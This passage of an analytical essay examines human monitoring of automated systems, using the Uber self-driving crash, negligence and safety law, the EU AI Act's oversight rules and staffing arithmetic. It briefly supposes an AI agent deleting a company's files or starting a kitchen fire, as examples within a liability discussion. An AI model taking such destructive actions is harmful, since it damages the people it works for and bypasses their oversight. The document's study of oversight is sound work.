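Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, and a colleague in the passenger seat noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made notes easier to enter, and using one operator per car allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB accepts that the tablet simplified the task, but points out that the remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it.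 The change also removed a colleague who might have spotted a hazard, and whose presence reminded the driver to pay attention and made it harder to do something like stream a television show.

Uber had given up another safeguard. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research reached a similar result on a closed course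 with a crash dummy and a bicycle.

Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It used motorised dummies to train operators for this, and operators said they routinely saw it on the road. Uber's software could not predict such crossings, yet the company left each operator to watch for them alone.

Even without the 18 cases, Uber could have learned about the danger from others. In 1997, the NTSB reported on complacency in the grounding of a passenger ship. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla that was partly driving itself, the NTSB asked six carmakers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers were engaged. That request went to makers of partly automated cars, but any company testing self-driving cars on public roads could have read it.

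Uber had no one whose job was to make these connections. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management.

### The findings, and the case against them

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. Uber contributed by inadequately assessing risks, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB blamed on the company's poor safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross there also contributed, and tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicated impairment. Weak oversight by Arizona's transport department was another contributing factor.

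The agency's findings do not assign fault or liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. The order of the list does not show how much responsibility each party bears.

The obvious objection is that streaming a television show is what HSE would call a violation, rather than a lapse of attention. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, company policy prohibited phone use, and Arizona law prohibits drivers from viewing video images. She put the phone in place before she set off, and she later faced a criminal charge. It may seem unfair to blame an employer for not expecting an employee to deliberately ignore the central duty of the job.

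The NTSB agrees that the operator's 26.5-second glance was deliberate, but says that prolonged visual distraction is "a typical effect of automation complacency" and that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, makes the same point in a separate statement. He says the operator looked at her phone 23 times in three minutes because she had completed the route 73 times without a crash.

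This is plausible, but the evidence from a single trip can't establish it. People also use phones in ordinary cars. According to records, the show was streaming from 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so nothing the system did on that trip could have prompted her to start, though trust built up over earlier trips might have. Video from her first weeks alone in the car could have helped show whether the habit grew with her confidence. Complacency can explain why looking away felt safe to her, but she still chose to do it.

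The objection is weaker against the claim that Uber should have foreseen the danger. Behaviour is foreseeable if people can be expected to engage in it, even deliberately. Shops, for example, expect theft. Uber had already caught 18 operators making much the same choice, which is better evidence about its own staff than any laboratory experiment.

The car was also unsafe when an operator was distracted for innocent reasons. Because the system held back braking without an alert, someone who spent those five seconds entering a note on the tablet, as the job sometimes required, or thinking about a sick child would have had the same single second to react. Uber might reasonably discipline an operator for streaming a show, but that would not fix a design in which a few seconds of inattention, for any reason, could kill someone.

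### What a company could have foreseen

Landsberg slightly overstates the case in calling the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place". Nobody at Uber could have predicted that the system would switch between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle" in that order, or that the pedestrian would be impaired and fail to get out of the way. Uber also had no known reason to single out this operator. She had no disciplinary record with the company, and no colleague had reported her.

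Hindsight makes the danger look more obvious than it was. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. None of the 37 involved a test car hitting a person. A manager who reviewed these incidents might have worried mostly about test cars being hit from behind.

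But a list of collisions doesn't show how often operators looked away when nothing went wrong, so Uber needed the video to find out. Uber could have foreseen the general conditions behind the crash: experimental software would sometimes misread what was in front of it, people would cross the road away from crosswalks, and some operators would look at their phones. It could also have foreseen that these conditions would eventually coincide.

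A rough calculation shows why, using invented figures. Suppose one operator in 20 looks away a third of the time, and that each year the fleet meets 100 emergencies in which only the operator can prevent a crash. If the emergencies come at random, the expected number that begin while the operator is looking away is:

100 × 1/20 × 1/3 ≈ 1.7 a year

Not all of these would end in a collision, since the operator might look up in time. The real figures could be much lower or higher. Uber could have estimated them, because it recorded its operators and logged each time they took over.

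A company should also be judged on what it knew when it made each decision. The NTSB does not say how many of the 18 cases came before Uber removed the second operator, and perhaps only a few did. By February 2018, however, Uber knew of all 18 and was still sending operators out alone. It should have anticipated a lapse by then, even if it did not foresee a death in Tempe, because its remaining safeguard was a person, operators were known to look at their phones, and hardly anyone was checking.

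### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph.

Uber put a second person back in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Operators had to sign the phone policy as a separate document, which had previously been part of a booklet. The company also set up an independent safety department under an experienced head.

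Uber also changed the cars. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on which braking system should have priority when both activated. It removed the one-second pause and let its own system brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. The new software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, this software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

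These changes do not prove that Uber should have made all of them earlier, because a fix can be easy to see only after an accident. Uber found that removing the pause did not increase false alarms at 25 mph, but the result might not hold at 45 mph. Other changes did not depend on new findings. Uber had used two operators only months before the crash, and it could have watched video from the cameras it already had.

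The NTSB asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety. Arizona imposed no special requirements on companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside, so other developers could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB therefore asked the state to make developers apply for permission to test, to require each application to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

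Pennsylvania had already issued guidance in 2018 that asks developers for measures against operator fatigue and inattention. Above 25 mph, it also calls for either a second operator or extra training for a single one. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Developers do not have to apply for a permit, but all six that were testing in the state had applied by the time of the NTSB's report.

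The NTSB made two further recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles. It asked NHTSA to require a safety report from every company testing self-driving systems on public roads, and to evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators. The reports were then voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62.

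NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports mandatory. It replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and that a voluntary approach was the best and quickest way to achieve transparency and safety. It said it would reconsider when there was more agreement.

In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told the US Senate that drivers are poor at monitoring automation. He also described an earlier request that NHTSA check whether carmakers limit partial automation to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA had replied that it had no plans to develop a way to check this, and would act if it found a pattern of safety defects. Sumwalt called this approach reactive and misguided.

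NHTSA's concern about measurement is reasonable, because a mandatory report is of little use if nobody can tell a good safety plan from a bad one. But some parts of a plan are easier to judge than others. It is much easier to ask how many people are in the car and who watches the video than to set a standard test for how well software recognises pedestrians. NHTSA did not dispute that operators lose attention, and it wrote that it shared NTSB's concerns about testing on public roads. Its decision left developers with no federal requirement to report how they would deal with inattentive operators, but after such a widely publicised death, none of them could plausibly say that the problem was unknown.

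## Who owes the duty, and how much it requires

Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm (quoted in Smart, Grimm and Hartzog, 2021, *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*). Uber created such a risk by putting the car on the road. A passer-by who saw Uber's operator looking down at her phone would have known something that her supervisors didn't, but American law would not normally have required the passer-by to act, because knowing about a danger does not by itself oblige anyone to reduce it.

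The argument's fourth premise, that whoever controls a predictable hazard must take reasonable steps against it, is therefore a little too broad. The law usually imposes a duty on whoever creates a hazard, but not on someone who merely has the power to reduce it. A premise limited to those who create the hazard still covers most organisations that rely on human monitors, because they build, sell or run the system being watched. It also seems fair, because these organisations profit from the system while pedestrians or a plant's neighbours bear some of the risk without having agreed to it.

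The second premise is that the organisation controls the conditions that produce lapses, but a duty can arise with less control. HSE tells its inspectors that a company should also consider risks from events outside its control if it can mitigate the consequences. For example, a carmaker decides what the car does when a tired driver stops responding.

### What the law asks of employers

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five things that someone suing for negligence in the United States must prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, proximate causation and injury. Factual causation means that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and proximate causation means that the two are linked closely enough for liability to be fair. A judge decides whether the duty existed, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. An employer, a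 carmaker, a software vendor or the person monitoring the system could owe the duty. A negligence claim arises only after an injury, and the law gives companies little detail in advance about what reasonable care involves.

British employers have a more specific duty, which applies before anything goes wrong. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires them to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". It covers "systems of work" as well as equipment, so it can apply to the length of a watch as well as the screen being watched. Section 3 gives employers a similar duty towards other people whom their business puts at risk, such as pedestrians. Breaking either section is a crime. HSE notes that in a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means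 the possibility of danger. HSE could therefore prosecute a company that left one exhausted operator in charge of a refinery, even if no accident had happened.

Monitors also have a duty under the Act, because section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care of themselves and of anyone their work affects. This gives some legal support to the rival view that the person who accepts the job of watching is responsible for watching, but the employee's duty does not replace the employer's.

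An employer can still point to an employee's carelessness in its defence. In a case against the traffic management company HTM, two workers had died when a mobile lighting tower touched an overhead power line. HTM wanted to argue that it had trained them properly and could not have expected what they did. The Court of Appeal allowed evidence about how likely the risk was. According to *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a commentary on the case by the law firm CMS, likelihood matters because the employer has to weigh the risk against the cost of removing it. This defence suits bizarre behaviour better than ordinary lapses, since a company that asks people to watch a reliable machine for hours can hardly argue that their attention is unlikely to wander.

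The nearest American equivalent is the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. It requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm to their employees. It is narrower than the British Act because it protects only employees. In Tempe it could have covered danger to the operator, but the pedestrian's family would have needed another basis for a claim, such as negligence.

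### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has specific rules on human oversight of AI, and divides the duties between providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it professionally. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended law, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

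Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and point out that it names no other. They question whether it should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the bias directly. Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias partly supports this criticism. A provider could tell every monitor about the bias and barely reduce it. The requirement is also hard to enforce, because it is rarely possible to tell from one wrong decision whether a monitor deferred to the machine or made an ordinary mistake, and for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

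The European Commission's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The article leaves them free to organise their own resources and sets no limit on the length of a shift or the number of decisions a person reviews in an hour. "Support" might cover both, but a company can easily read it more narrowly. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the person assigned to oversight has time to do it.

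The division of labour is also awkward because the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, while Laux and Ruschemeier note that its causes include organisational factors. The deployer controls some of these factors, such as how many cases a monitor must clear in a morning, even though the provider designs the screen.

The Act is much more demanding for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

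None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain systems in education and asylum, and a year later for AI in certain regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. Work on the standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

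The rules also exempt most systems on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore buy a recruitment system in mid-2027 and use it for years without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The same regulation moves machinery out of the AI Act's main product rules and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

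Even then, the Act will do little for drivers and programmers. Cars fall mostly under separate vehicle rules, and someone who drives for private purposes is not a deployer. An AI agent that helps write ordinary software is not normally high-risk. People harmed when a driver or programmer misses something will have to rely mainly on older law.

### Laws, standards and codes of ethics

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They matter in court because a judge or jury must decide what a reasonable company would have done, and a standard records what specialists thought sensible. *How Safe is Safe Enough* (Chizek, 2017) explains how American product cases treat regulations and standards. In most states, breaking a mandatory safety regulation counts automatically as negligence, but complying with one is usually not a complete defence. Following a voluntary standard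 can help show that a product was reasonably safe, though the injured person can argue that a careful manufacturer would have gone further.

British regulators also use standards to decide when a company has done too little. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems on which safety depends, such as the controls of a level crossing. *Duty of care and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019) reports that the Health and Safety Executive has used it since the late 1990s as a guide to when to take enforcement action. A company that ignores the standard therefore takes a legal risk, even though the standard is voluntary.

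The engineers who write standards don't always have the legal duty of care in mind. Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, was in a small group discussing changes to IEC 61508 when the group's chair said, "we are not concerned with the law here". The 2010 edition recommends that companies analyse foreseeable security threats, but does not explicitly require them to act on the threats they find. A company could fully comply with that part and still breach its duty of care.

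Following common practice does not guarantee that an organisation has met its duty. HSE warns companies not to assume that something is good practice just because everyone in the industry does it. The American judge Learned Hand took the same view in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held that an entire industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend a stream of approval requests that users barely read just by showing that its competitors did the same.

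Codes of professional ethics bind individuals more than companies. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to put public safety first. If someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life, they must tell their employer and any other appropriate authority. An engineer could have cited this when Uber removed the second operator from its cars. But the code does not legally oblige the employer to listen, and many software developers do not belong to a profession that could discipline them.

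### Two tests of "enough"

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The owner was negligent if it had not taken a precaution for which:

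B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours. The best-known American formula for reasonable care therefore comes from a dispute about whether someone should have been keeping watch.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the harm it can be expected to prevent:

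B < (P before − P after) × L

Juries rarely do this arithmetic. Abungu says they weigh how likely an injury was, how severe it could have been and what precautions were available.

The British test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about the death of a miner when the side of an underground road collapsed. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by a social care charity, the law required mine owners to make these roads secure unless they could prove that it was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith explained what they had to prove. The owner should put the risk on one side of a scale and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. It could refuse a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them. As a formula, the employer must take the precaution unless:

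cost > k × benefit

Here k is a number greater than 1. If k were 1, the test would be much the same as Hand's. The courts have never said how large k should be, and HSE has no formula for it, but some HSE divisions use rules of thumb. HSE's nuclear inspectors start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, they use 2 when the risk is low and 10 when it is high. A company cannot argue that it is too poor to pay, because HSE holds richer competitors to the same standard.

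Some lawyers doubt that this is the right test. SHP, a British magazine for safety professionals, reports that in *Baker*, a case under older factory legislation, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. SHP also notes that *Edwards* was a compensation claim from 25 years before the 1974 Act. If the critics are right, k should be closer to 1 and employers may refuse some precautions that HSE would expect them to take.

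### A second observer or a camera

The following example is illustrative and its figures are invented. A company tests self-driving cars with one operator in each. Adding a second observer would cost $100,000 a year per vehicle and cut the yearly chance of a death from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,500. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, which is roughly the size of figure that US regulators use, the observer's yearly benefit is:

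(1/500 − 1/1,500) × $10 million ≈ $13,300

A camera that sounds an alert when the operator looks away costs $2,000 a year and achieves half the reduction, so its benefit is about $6,700.

Under Hand's test, the company must install the camera because its benefit is more than three times its cost. The company need not hire the observer, who would cost 7.5 times the benefit. The British test also requires the camera. It requires the observer if the factor is 10, but not if it is 2 or 3.

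It isn't obvious which factor applies, because HSE assesses the risk to an individual, such as the person most exposed. A 1 in 500 chance of killing someone seems high overall, but if the danger is spread across all the pedestrians in a city, each of them faces a very small risk from any one car.

The order in which the company considers the two measures can also matter. HSE compares each option with the present situation and, if several pass, expects the company to choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper. With a factor of 10, a company that has neither measure could not install only the camera. But if it already has a camera, and the remaining yearly risk is 1 in 750, an observer who prevented two-thirds of the remaining deaths would be worth about $8,900. The observer's $100,000 cost is more than ten times that, so the company would not have to add one.

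The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. All figures are per vehicle per year.

| Assumption | Observer: cost | Observer: benefit | Camera: cost | Camera: benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $100,000 | $13,300 | $2,000 | $6,700 |
| Deaths are ten times as likely | $100,000 | $133,000 | $2,000 | $67,000 |
| Deaths are a tenth as likely | $100,000 | $1,330 | $2,000 | $670 |
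| One observer watches ten vehicles remotely, equally well | $10,000 | $13,300 | $2,000 | $6,700 |
| Operators ignore most alerts, so the camera achieves a tenth of the observer's reduction | $100,000 | $13,300 | $2,000 | $1,330 |

Even the observer passes Hand's test on the most dangerous vehicles, but neither measure passes on the safest. The remote observer is good value only if a person can watch ten vehicles as well as they can watch one, which is doubtful because competing work reduces attention. In the last row, the camera fails Hand's test because people ignore its alerts, so the company needs to find out how its operators respond to alerts before it relies on the camera.

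The cost of a precaution can also be hard to determine. Uber's second operator took notes as well as helping to keep watch. When HSE calculates the cost of a safety measure, it subtracts any benefit to the company. If the notes were worth $60,000 a year, the second operator's net cost would be $40,000, or three times the safety benefit.

HSE does not let a company rely on such a calculation alone, or use one to undermine established good practice. If two people per car were good practice for experimental vehicles, a company could not remove one person simply because a calculation supported doing so. HSE also advises companies to vary their assumptions, especially when trying to show that they need not do more. In this example, the camera would still be worth buying if it prevented only a third as many deaths as expected.

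### Warnings and contracts

Companies might object that they have already met their duty by telling the people who monitor their systems what to do. Tesla tells drivers to watch the road, Anthropic tells users to review commands, and both groups choose to use the product.

Warnings have some value. Chizek says that manufacturers owe consumers warnings about a product's dangers as well as a reasonably safe product, and a driver who knows about a danger can decide not to take the risk. The best warnings are specific. Smart and colleagues compare a warning that an automated car works reliably only on paved roads with a broad disclaimer that it may behave unpredictably. Drivers can learn from the warning where not to use the car, but the disclaimer leaves them to accept a large risk with little guidance. A company can give a specific warning only if it has tested the product well enough to know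 where it fails.

The instruction to "pay attention at all times" is specific, but people cannot reliably follow it. In Chizek's order of precedence for reducing hazards, as in the hierarchy of controls, warnings come after safer design and safety devices. A court may still put much of the blame on a driver who ignored a warning, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* a Florida jury held the carmaker partly responsible for a fatal crash despite its warnings.

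More basically, contracts bind only the people who agree to them, and the pedestrian in Tempe had not accepted Uber's terms. British law also prevents a business from using a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and an employer cannot use an employment contract to opt out of the 1974 Act.

The objection is stronger when the only loss is money. If an AI agent deletes a company's files after an employee approves the command, the contract between the vendor and the company may well settle who pays. Abungu deals only with personal injury, partly because the law has long given it more weight than economic loss. Many failures to supervise AI agents will cause no physical harm, so the vendor's legal duty to prevent them may be much weaker than a carmaker's.

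### Harms that are hard to foresee

Another objection is that nobody can take reasonable precautions against an AI system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Abungu describes the legal scholar Yavar Bathaee's version of this argument, which asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot.

Negligence law requires less foresight than this suggests. In most American states, a jury can find that someone was careless even if the exact injury was not foreseeable. Abungu gives the example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent because they created the same range of dangers. Similarly, a company that gives an AI agent control of a kitchen can foresee that it might start a fire without foreseeing why it would switch on the stove at 3 am.

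Abungu goes further and argues that AI developers are responsible for this unpredictability because they chose performance over systems that people can understand. This argument is only partly convincing, since Abungu also describes how far researchers are from interpreting large AI models. A developer may have no alternative that is equally capable and more transparent, but it can still decide whether to connect the agent to a stove.

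Smart and colleagues make the more practical argument that although developers cannot fully control complex machines, they can control how much they test them and what they tell other people about the results. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor. Smart and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have thought of this because sleeping on the floor is less common in Europe and the Americas. But a company selling vacuum cleaners in South Korea could have known that people there might sleep on the floor.

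The objection is weaker still when a company has assigned someone to watch the system. The company did so because it expected mistakes that it could not list in advance, so it cannot say that it had no reason to expect any. It also doesn't need to predict the AI's behaviour to know that people miss rare faults.

An injured person may still lose on proximate causation if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if it came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if nobody would have expected that person to be in danger. States also differ on whether foreseeability matters in deciding if a duty exists. Arizona and Wisconsin exclude it, while most other states consider it, often by looking closely at the particular injury. The same accident could therefore lead to liability in one state and not in another.

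A risk is not zero just because its size is uncertain. Suppose the company in the earlier example thinks the yearly chance of a death is equally likely to be 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, which averages to about 1 in 1,000. If the camera still prevented a third of deaths, it would be worth about $3,400 a year, which is more than it costs. A company with no idea of the probability could start by planting a few known errors and counting how many its monitors catch.

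## Staffing, shift length and the design of the watching task

An organisation that wants its monitors to miss fewer faults can remove the need for a monitor, change what the monitor does, add people or shorten the watch. Removing the need for a monitor comes first under the hierarchy of controls, because it also removes the chance of a monitor's attention failing.

### Removing the monitor

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), a first-hand account from the project that became Waymo, describes how Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project in the autumn of 2012. The volunteers used them for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to pay attention 100% of the time. They signed forms promising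 to do so, and they knew they were on camera.

Over the following weeks, the volunteers reported that their commutes had become less tiring. One woman now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family. But the volunteers had promised to pay attention, and they didn't. While his car was travelling at 65 mph, one turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. These volunteers were adults who had agreed in writing to keep watch, which is the kind of agreement the rival view relies on.

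Google considered building features to keep drivers engaged. Waymo cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take over. At freeway speed, a car covers more than a quarter of a mile in 17 seconds. A driver who has just taken over may still not understand the surrounding traffic. Google decided instead to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because such cars could also carry people who cannot drive.

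The account omits how many people took part and how often they looked away, and by 2015 Google had a commercial reason to present full automation as the better path. Still, it gave up a product its testers liked, which suggests it took the problem seriously.

Removing the need for a human monitor is expensive and slow. If drivers catch nine in ten of a car's dangerous errors, removing the driver makes the car safer only if engineers cut those errors by more than nine-tenths. Until then, someone has to watch the car. Google designed a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel and put it on public roads in June 2015, but Fortune (2015) reported that the company was fitting removable ones to let test drivers take over and to comply with California's rules. Uber's operator in Tempe had a similar interim job. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but most cars that can steer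 themselves still depend on a driver.

Removing the human monitor from a software task can be much cheaper. When Anthropic made an automated check the default for its programming tool, the check already caught many more of the dangerous commands in the company's test than people did. It still missed about one in nine, and users who no longer read commands will get less practice at recognising dangerous ones.

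### Keeping the operator active

If the monitor has to stay, the organisation can give them some of the machine's work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), using a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency study. Participants had other work to do while an automated routine managed the engines. The experiment ran for three 30-minute sessions.

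One group took over the engine task from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed it back. In another group, only the people who had been detecting too few failures took over. The remaining participants left the automation on throughout. Everyone was poor at detecting failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken over the task detected significantly more failures, even though the automation was running again.

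Nobody in the experiment spent those ten minutes resting instead, so it is unclear why the manual work helped. It may have reminded participants what a fault looks like, made them trust the routine less or simply interrupted the monotony. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, too soon to show whether the benefit would last for a whole shift. But *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists seven studies, including this one, as evidence that shifting work between person and machine improves performance, reduces workload and preserves skills. It aims to keep the operator's workload within a suitable band, since too little work can be as disastrous as too much.

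The main drawback is that a person does part of a job the machine may do better. Suppose a plant's controller handles 9,000 events in a shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while a person gets one in 100 wrong. The controller alone would make nine errors. If the operator takes over for a ninth of the shift, as in the experiment, they handle 1,000 events and make ten errors, while the controller makes eight. Those ten errors alone exceed the nine the controller would have made, so the arrangement could make the plant less safe even if the operator noticed every controller fault after returning to monitoring. A company with such a reliable machine should schedule manual work for periods when errors do little harm, or have operators practise on a simulator.

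Giving manual work only to people who need it reduces its drawbacks, but the organisation must then know how many faults each person catches, which it can measure by planting test items.

Extra work can also be harmful if it takes the monitor's eyes off the hazard, as entering notes on a tablet did for Uber's lone operators. A driver who steers by hand for ten minutes in every hour has to watch the road, whereas one who answers quiz questions on a dashboard screen may be wide awake and still miss a pedestrian. For the user of an AI agent, the equivalent of steering might be writing part of the program themselves, rather than filling in a form about each command they approve.

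### What a second person adds

Commercial aviation has relied on two-person crews for decades, and EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights by any jet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two simulator experiments.

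A second pilot can cross-check the first pilot's decisions. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a simulated medical emergency in which a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The mistake was discovered only when the other pilot returned to the cockpit and they went through the decision. Software can cross-check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace a colleague for all of them.

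A second pilot can also notice that the first is ill. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, and 90 seconds on average. A flight attendant who looked in every 15 minutes would take seven and a half minutes on average, even if they recognised the problem at once. A cargo flight may have no attendant. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A second pilot can see that the first is sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask about it.

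Flying alone also makes monitoring harder. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Pilots said they were bored, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep, although they rated their workload as comfortable or lower. The planned solo periods last 120 to 150 minutes, whereas current guidance limits cockpit naps to 45 minutes. Healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, and a pilot flying alone can't leave the seat.

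A sleeping colleague is a poor backup in an emergency. Sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within that time. Crews in a simulator handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

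EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that having one pilot at work was as safe as having two. This is weaker than a finding that it is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers full details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, and those systems might work well. EASA wants to try such technology first in cockpits that still have two working pilots. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already moved its decision back from 2027. In aviation, then, those who want to remove a person from the watch must first show that safety won't suffer, a requirement Uber did not face when it removed its second operator.

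Adding a second person is usually the most expensive of these measures, because the organisation pays another salary for as long as the system runs. But removing that person doesn't always save much. Rutten and colleagues expect the proposed flights to require spending on automation, procedures and training, while the savings would depend on regulators letting pilots work longer hours, which the researchers saw no sign of.

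Two people monitoring together are not twice as effective as one if each assumes that the other is checking. Both may also be watching the same monotonous display in the middle of the night. Many pilots in the survey had fallen asleep on duty or seen a colleague do so. Research has found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and pairing searchers did not eliminate their tendency to miss rare targets.

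An organisation can reduce this problem by giving each person a distinct job. Airline crews do this by making one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring. When two people have to check the same decision, it helps if neither sees the other's answer first. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm biometric matches separately.

### Remote workers and driverless fleets

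Companies that run driverless taxis still employ people who can help a car from a distance. The number of cars per remote worker is a poor measure of how well the fleet is watched unless we also know what the worker does. A worker can serve many cars if they only respond when a car signals that it needs help, but very few if they have to spot errors that the car hasn't detected.

When cars ask for help, the danger is that nobody is free to answer. Suppose each car calls once every five hours and a call takes three minutes on average, so that each car uses 1% of a worker's time. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the way that the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait for a single worker is:

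average wait = [busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)] × average call length

The busy share is the proportion of time the worker spends on calls. A similar but longer formula covers several workers who share one queue. These are the results for some invented fleets:

| Cars | Workers | Cars per worker | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 20 seconds |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 3 minutes |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 12 minutes |
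| 250 | 5 | 50 | 9 seconds |

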